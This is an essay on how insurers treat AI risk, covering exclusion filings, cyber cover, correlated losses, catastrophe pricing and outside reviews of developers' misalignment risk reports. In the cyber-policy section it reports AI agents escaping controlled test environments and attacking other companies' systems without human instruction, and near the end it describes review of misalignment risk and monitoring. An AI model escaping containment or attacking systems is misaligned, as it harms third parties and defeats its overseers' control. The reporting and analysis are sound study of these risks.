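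Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. Each record is for a filing in one state, so the total is not a count of policies, insurers or customers. An insurer that files one form in every state presumably creates about fifty records, and sixty such insurers would create 3,000. "In force" means that the insurer may use the form in that state. It might attach the form to every policy, only to policies for customers that rely heavily on AI, or to none.

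There are few figures on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms. In April, a broker at Gallagher told Business Insurance, in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, that "a few carriers" were starting to. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the launch, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for what the forms exclude, had predicted that 95% of carriers would use them immediately. That forecast looks far too high.

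Fehling and colleagues, two lawyers and a broker, advise companies to ask insurers to remove AI exclusions and to switch insurers if necessary. They considered the early exclusions fairly easy to avoid because most other insurers didn't yet use them. An insurer that excludes AI from a general policy also risks losing the whole account, since almost every business now uses AI somewhere.

Many policies therefore don't mention AI. A Gallagher report in February found that most wordings didn't specifically address it (Souter, 2026, *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*). In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a divided market in which most carriers' policies didn't address AI.

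CSIS also offers a table of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight lines of business, with 90 of the 112 combinations marked "Excluded". CSIS presents this as a picture of insurers' retreat, but new AI exclusions account for only a small part of these gaps in corporate insurance. Many of the combinations would be uncovered for any technology. Patent infringement, for example, normally needs a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved.

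### British wording and cyber policies

British insurers have moved further than US insurers toward stating that AI is covered. In October 2026, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some UK insurers were adopting wording that confirms AI cover across major commercial lines, while US carriers still focused on exclusions. CFC, a London insurer, had added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June.

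Part of the contrast may come from US exclusions being easier to see. US insurers generally file standard wording with state regulators, so anyone can count the exclusions. British insurers don't need approval for their wording, and no comparable record exists.

The line of business seems to matter as much as the country. In August, Reuters interviewed executives and analysts about cyber insurance and found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI rather than excluding it (carried by Carrier Management, 2026). QBE, an Australian insurer, called AI a "risk amplifier" and said its cyber policies would still pay when an AI event led to a conventional cyber incident. The British insurer Beazley said it was developing new cover, and MSIG's US arm said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording. A US broker interviewed in Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping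 into insurance* also said that most cyber insurers were confirming cover.

These insurers had recent reasons to worry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction, though with no reported damage. An agent could also cause a loss while using access its owner gave it, in which case there may be no intruder as a cyber policy defines the term. Even so, cyber insurers did not generally exclude AI.

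Policies that explicitly cover AI can still limit that coverage. In April, the Financial Times saw QBE and Beazley documents that would cap payouts for some AI losses at roughly 10% of the policy's value, or about $1 million on a $10 million policy, according to Life Insurance International. Beazley said its drafts weren't in any active policy, and QBE said it was "not retreating". Some UK insurers avoid naming AI risks because a list of covered risks might imply that everything else is excluded, according to Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*.

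### Do exclusions mean that insurers expect catastrophe?

Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* treated the 2025 filings as a sign of how the insurance industry feels about AI, and said insurers were "begging" regulators to let them exclude it. Inferring from this that insurers expect a catastrophe requires three premises: that they are in fact excluding AI, that they exclude what they expect to be ruinous, and that the losses they fear are severe in the sense used in AI safety.

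Filings show that dozens of US insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI from general liability policies, but nobody has published how often they use it. Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to cover AI instead.

Insurers exclude risks for different reasons, so an exclusion alone doesn't show that they expect ruinous losses. A standard US general liability policy excludes most car accidents and injuries to the insured company's own employees because other policies cover them. It also excludes war, but there the concern is catastrophic losses.

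The choice of exclusions is also little evidence that insurers expect severe harm. Berkley aimed its absolute exclusion at policies that mostly pay for financial losses and lawsuits against executives and professionals. An insurer that chose CG 40 48 would stop covering AI-generated defamation but keep covering deaths, which would be strange if it expected mass casualties. CG 40 47 does remove coverage for deaths, but it also removes coverage for minor property damage.

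Four reasons more ordinary than fear of catastrophe could also explain the exclusions. The first is that insurers lack claims data, and the few known losses vary so much that an average would mean little. CSIS notes that false or fabricated AI content cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. If missing data is the main reason, insurers should start replacing exclusions with priced coverage as claims accumulate, beginning with the uses of AI they understand best.

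Legal liability is also unclear. "Nobody knows who's liable if things go wrong," Rajiv Dattani of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company told the Financial Times. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a company that deploys its models may have to bear most of a large loss. If unclear liability worries insurers, exclusions should become rarer after courts settle who pays, and should be less common where the law is clear.

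Of insurers' reasons for excluding AI, fear of many simultaneous claims comes closest to a concern about severe risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer with this worry could exclude shared failures and still cover isolated ones. Chubb has done something like this, agreeing to cover certain AI incidents but not "widespread" events, according to Tom's Hardware. Chubb's wording is better evidence of concern about very large losses than the ISO forms. But a widespread event could be thousands of companies losing money on the same faulty software, with nobody hurt and people still in control of the system.

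Finally, insurers may want to move AI into a separately priced policy, as they did with cyber. Gallagher Re's respondents expected new AI policies and specialized endorsements more often than exclusions. If insurers are doing this, those that exclude AI should soon offer the cover back for an extra premium. This had hardly happened in the US general liability market by August. Rosanes found no replacement cover from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer, whereas businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks.

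Missing data and unclear liability seem to explain the broad ISO exclusion forms best, since both make even small claims hard to price. Insurers' wish to keep their options open probably matters too. Filing an exclusion costs little compared with an expensive claim the insurer didn't expect to cover, and AIG filed for exclusions while saying it had no plans to use them. The most useful evidence would be insurers' internal pricing papers and their reinsurers' demands. If the pricing papers contained estimates of mass-casualty events, they would support the view that insurers exclude AI because they fear a catastrophe, in a way that the public filings don't.

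### Rewarding good risk management instead

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding it* argues that insurers should make good AI governance a condition of full cover rather than exclude AI risk. The essay appears on the OECD's AI policy site but gives its authors' views, not the organization's. Under its proposal, customers would test their systems for bias and vulnerability to attack, document their models and plan for incidents, and those that did this well would pay less. Cyber insurers already have applicants fill in long security questionnaires and charge less for strong safeguards. Insurers could take their AI requirements from existing frameworks, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

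The proposal has a clear advantage over exclusion, which can make a customer's AI safer only by leaving the customer to bear the loss. Some insurers are trying it. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover.

Insurers would likely reply that they can't check the answers. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it. There is also little evidence yet on which governance practices reduce claims, so an insurer wouldn't know how large a discount to give. According to the essay, insurers lost heavily in 2008 on mortgage products they couldn't assess, and were at fault for not demanding more transparency. An underwriter could instead conclude from those losses that it should refuse to cover risks it can't assess.

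Better evidence and independent audits could answer much of that objection. They would help less with a fault in a model that thousands of companies share, because a well-governed company can still be harmed when its supplier's model fails.

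## What insurance prices can show about severe AI risks

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so one could argue that they would charge for severe AI risk if it were real, and that modest premiums would therefore mean the danger is modest.

The argument holds only if the insurer would bear the loss from a disaster, its premium mainly reflects the loss it expects, it can estimate that loss, and someone with enough money to pay for it would be legally liable. All four conditions are doubtful for severe AI risk.

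### A premium covers only what the insurer could pay

Mosaic chose a limit of $15 million for its first AI policies. If AI had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the policyholder would be liable for it, the insurer's expected payout under a policy with that limit would be $15,000 a year. Society's expected loss would be $100 million a year, more than 6,000 times as much. The insurer would charge the same whether the disaster cost $15 million or $1 trillion.

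The premium should still depend on how likely the disaster is. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected payout would be $150,000, compared with $15,000 at 1 in 1,000. But outsiders see only a single price for everything the policy covers. If the policyholder also has a 2% chance of losing an ordinary $15 million lawsuit, that adds $300,000 to the expected payout. A 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster then raises the total by 5%, and outsiders couldn't tell whether an increase that small came from the disaster risk or from the insurer being slightly more cautious about lawsuits.

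Insurance policies often don't cover severe disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it "all but guaranteed" that AI developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The price of such a policy includes nothing for those events, however likely the insurer thinks they are. An insurer could also ignore the risk of human extinction, whatever its probability, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

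### Correlated losses cost more to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss during the year. The expected total is 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will be close to that. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. The total will exceed $130 million less than once in 500 years.

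Now suppose all the policyholders use the same AI model, and one fault in it would trigger every claim. The expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining one.

To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs access to nearly $10 billion. If investors want a 5% annual return for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to charge nearly $60,000 per policy before its other costs. With independent losses, it needs only about $30 million beyond the expected claims and can charge just over $10,000. The price can therefore differ sixfold even when the insurer expects the same amount of harm.

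The correlated portfolio can also look safer than it is. The chance of eight years without a claim is 0.99^8, or 92%. An insurer that ignored the correlation and charged $10,000 would probably report eight very profitable years while taking customers from more careful competitors. The underwriters responsible might retire before the mistake eventually cost the insurer money.

### Pricing without a claims record

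Premiums do not always reflect real dangers, as terrorism insurance shows. Before September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies and mispriced it. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that they limited the cover or stopped selling it after losing $32.5 billion. Cyber insurers also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

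But insurers can sometimes price rare disasters well. Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, or once a year among 400 working reactors. That was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout finds that insurers price catastrophes well when they cover them knowingly, but few insurers knowingly cover catastrophes caused by AI. AI is also harder to study than nuclear reactors were, because developers replace their models every few months, while reactors changed slowly.

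*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price AI insurance without waiting for claims. Its formula multiplies the probability of an incident by its severity and the amount of AI use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of correlated claims, and adds a profit margin. Insurers would use performance tests to estimate the probability, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, to estimate how severe a failure could be.

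This could work for a customer-service agent that testers can run thousands of times. For severe risk, the adjustment for correlated claims might account for most of the price, and Trout and colleagues say insurers' uncertainty is greatest there. An insurer could put an assumed number into the formula, but the premium would mostly reflect that assumption.

### Someone has to be liable and able to pay

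Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. If terrorists used an AI model to help make a virus, but courts decided the model's developer wasn't responsible, the developer's insurer would owe the victims nothing. The correct premium for that risk would therefore be close to zero, however many people died. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to a California policy group that insurance without liability won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

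A liable company may also be unable to pay. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, with damages that bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. A company worth $50 billion loses everything whether it owes $60 billion or $6 trillion, so it has little financial reason to insure against the larger amount.

Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, might bring some of this risk into premiums. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes using them to charge companies for near misses, where a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Insurers that covered such awards would have to consider how bad an accident could have been as well as the damage it did. This would work only if smaller accidents happened before a catastrophe.

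### Where private insurance ends

Insurability depends on many of the same conditions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traditional tests of insurability to six and applies them to individual AI threats. The table compares the results for false chatbot output and for the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies build on.

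| Condition for insurability | False output | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Not met |
| Buyers can afford a premium that insurers would accept | Met | Not met |
| The policyholder doesn't cause the loss deliberately or take more risk because of the cover | Met | Met |

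The "met" entry for false output assumes that each company's losses are mostly separate. If a change to a popular model made it invent facts for thousands of customers at once, the resulting losses would belong in the other column.

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They could identify a position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and classed 243 as expressly covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. No public product covered the combined losses that a shared model's failure would cause across many insurers. The counts rest mainly on public materials such as product pages, so they show what insurers say they cover rather than what they would pay.

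Insurance coverage is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI risk is. In a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, the researchers found none caused by model drift, although seven products covered it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products covered it. Incident databases probably miss gradual drift, but insurers also seem to prefer risks they can measure. A risk can also be uninsurable without being severe. Leung and colleagues put AI washing outside conventional insurance because executives who knowingly mislead investors about their use of AI cause their own losses.

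Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They place "societal-scale" risks, including biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, beyond that capacity. Trout's 2025 paper gives a similar limit. The largest single policies he found were in the low billions, and he estimated that the most coverage any company could assemble was $20 billion, which would cover a fifth of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

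Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another against losses above the private insurance ceiling, and that governments could cover the largest losses. US nuclear power is already insured this way. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and any further cover would come from the government.

Many of the report's authors have a commercial interest in its recommendations. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI liability insurance tied to its own audit standard. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, or the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The report says its listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim. Its forecast that insurers could offer billions of dollars in AI cover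 by 2030 deserves particular caution, since AIUC would benefit if customers and investors believed it. Its admission that private insurers can't cover the worst cases is less obviously self-serving, although insurers would benefit from a government backstop.

Zurich, a Swiss insurer, and the University of St. Gallen reached a similar division in November 2026. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, they sorted AI risks into four zones:

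- limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once;
- errors that are hard to understand, where the decision process or liability is unclear;
- systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone can determine in advance.

The researchers based the zones on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so the zones show how one insurer thinks about AI and don't independently measure the danger. The study's most useful point is that buying from different suppliers may not make losses independent. Two models from different companies could make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, even if neither company has an outage.

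Zurich treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, though insurers can also make these changes for more ordinary reasons.

### The prices AI developers face

AI developers' own insurance is one possible place to look for a price on severe risk. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. One person said the true amount was much lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds. Anthropic was using its own money toward its copyright settlement. Both companies also had ordinary business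 insurance, according to Asianet Newsable.

This shortage is weak evidence that insurers fear a catastrophe. Copyright owners were already suing AI companies for billions of dollars, which is enough to make an insurer cautious about a large policy.

Trout's estimate, based on conversations with insurers, is closer to a price for severe risk. He expects a few specialist insurers to charge AI developers about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He thinks probably no insurer would sell more than $500 million of cover.

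Besides expected claims, a 6% price has to cover the cost of capital and a margin for not knowing the odds, and these could make up most of it. If it covered only expected claims, it could suggest that insurers expect to pay the full limit about once every 17 years. The figures are also Trout's estimates, not offers from insurers. So neither this high price nor a low price on an ordinary AI policy shows how likely a catastrophe is.

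A catastrophe bond might give a clearer signal. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue bonds whose investors receive regular payments but lose money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. The bond's price would reflect the risk of that event alone. However, Leung and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on a suitable trigger, and Trout and colleagues that investors know far less than the developers do. Investors might also ignore the worst outcomes, since a bond payment would be worth little to them afterward.

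### Could insurance still make developers safer?

Insurance could influence AI developers even if its prices reveal little, but Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that it would in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). They report that most cyber insurers came to set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, although the US Department of Homeland Security had hoped in 2012 that insurers would spread good security by offering discounts for it. Insurers relied on questionnaires that couldn't show whether a company had set up its protections properly, and a company that improved its security often paid about the same as before. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess.

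*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers often didn't learn which protections worked. This was partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes avoided recording which protections the policyholder had, since those records could have helped someone sue the policyholder. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments required companies to report AI incidents, audit their systems and test them.

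Trout argues that even if premiums are crude, they would still rise with the scale of a developer's activity. Suppose two developers of the same size each pay $20 million, though only one spends heavily on safety. The careful one gets no reward, as Schwarcz and Wolff warn. But if either doubles its deployment and its premium doubles too, it has to pay now for some of the damage it might cause later. Trout thinks this would slow a race in which each company has reasons to neglect rare disasters.

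The weakness in this argument is that the leading developers could easily afford the premiums, so buying insurance probably wouldn't slow them down much. Trout proposes requiring them to carry about $2 billion of catastrophe cover. A premium of 10% of the limit would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the investor funds that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Trout himself says that the major developers could afford the premiums.

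The conditions insurers set could matter more than the price they charge. Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could inspect members and refuse cover to those without adequate safeguards. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, because all would pay for a disaster. He would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) similarly favors mandatory insurance over auditors whom developers choose, because insurers would risk their own capital.

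Schwarcz and Wolff's objection still applies to a mutual, which would have to know which safeguards work. The record of cyber insurance leaves it unclear whether a mutual could learn this. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which insured German businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% in four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer or chosen customers who were already safer.

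Schwarcz and Wolff are more convincing about premiums, while Trout is more convincing about what a specialized insurer could do with the power to refuse cover. They agree that more disclosure is needed, and they welcome the California law that requires large AI developers to report their safeguards.

### Tests and outside reviews

Evidence about severe risk has to come mainly from studying AI systems and the companies that build them. Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasons for believing its models won't cause a catastrophe.

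METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published such a review in October 2026, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

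If limited capabilities are the main reason for low risk, a more capable model could make the assessment obsolete, so an insurer should be able to change the terms when Anthropic releases one. The insurer should also ask for confidential evidence, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. METR had also received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for an earlier review (METR, 2026).

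METR is independent of Anthropic, but it has a link to the insurance business. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. An underwriter at a rival insurer might therefore want a second opinion.

The underwriter could not turn METR's judgment into a premium. "Low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. At a $15 million limit, the expected payout would be $15,000 in the first case and $150 in the second. The review also concerned misalignment, so it wouldn't help the underwriter price an attack by someone who misused the model. Nor could the underwriter use it to estimate how much a court would make Anthropic pay.
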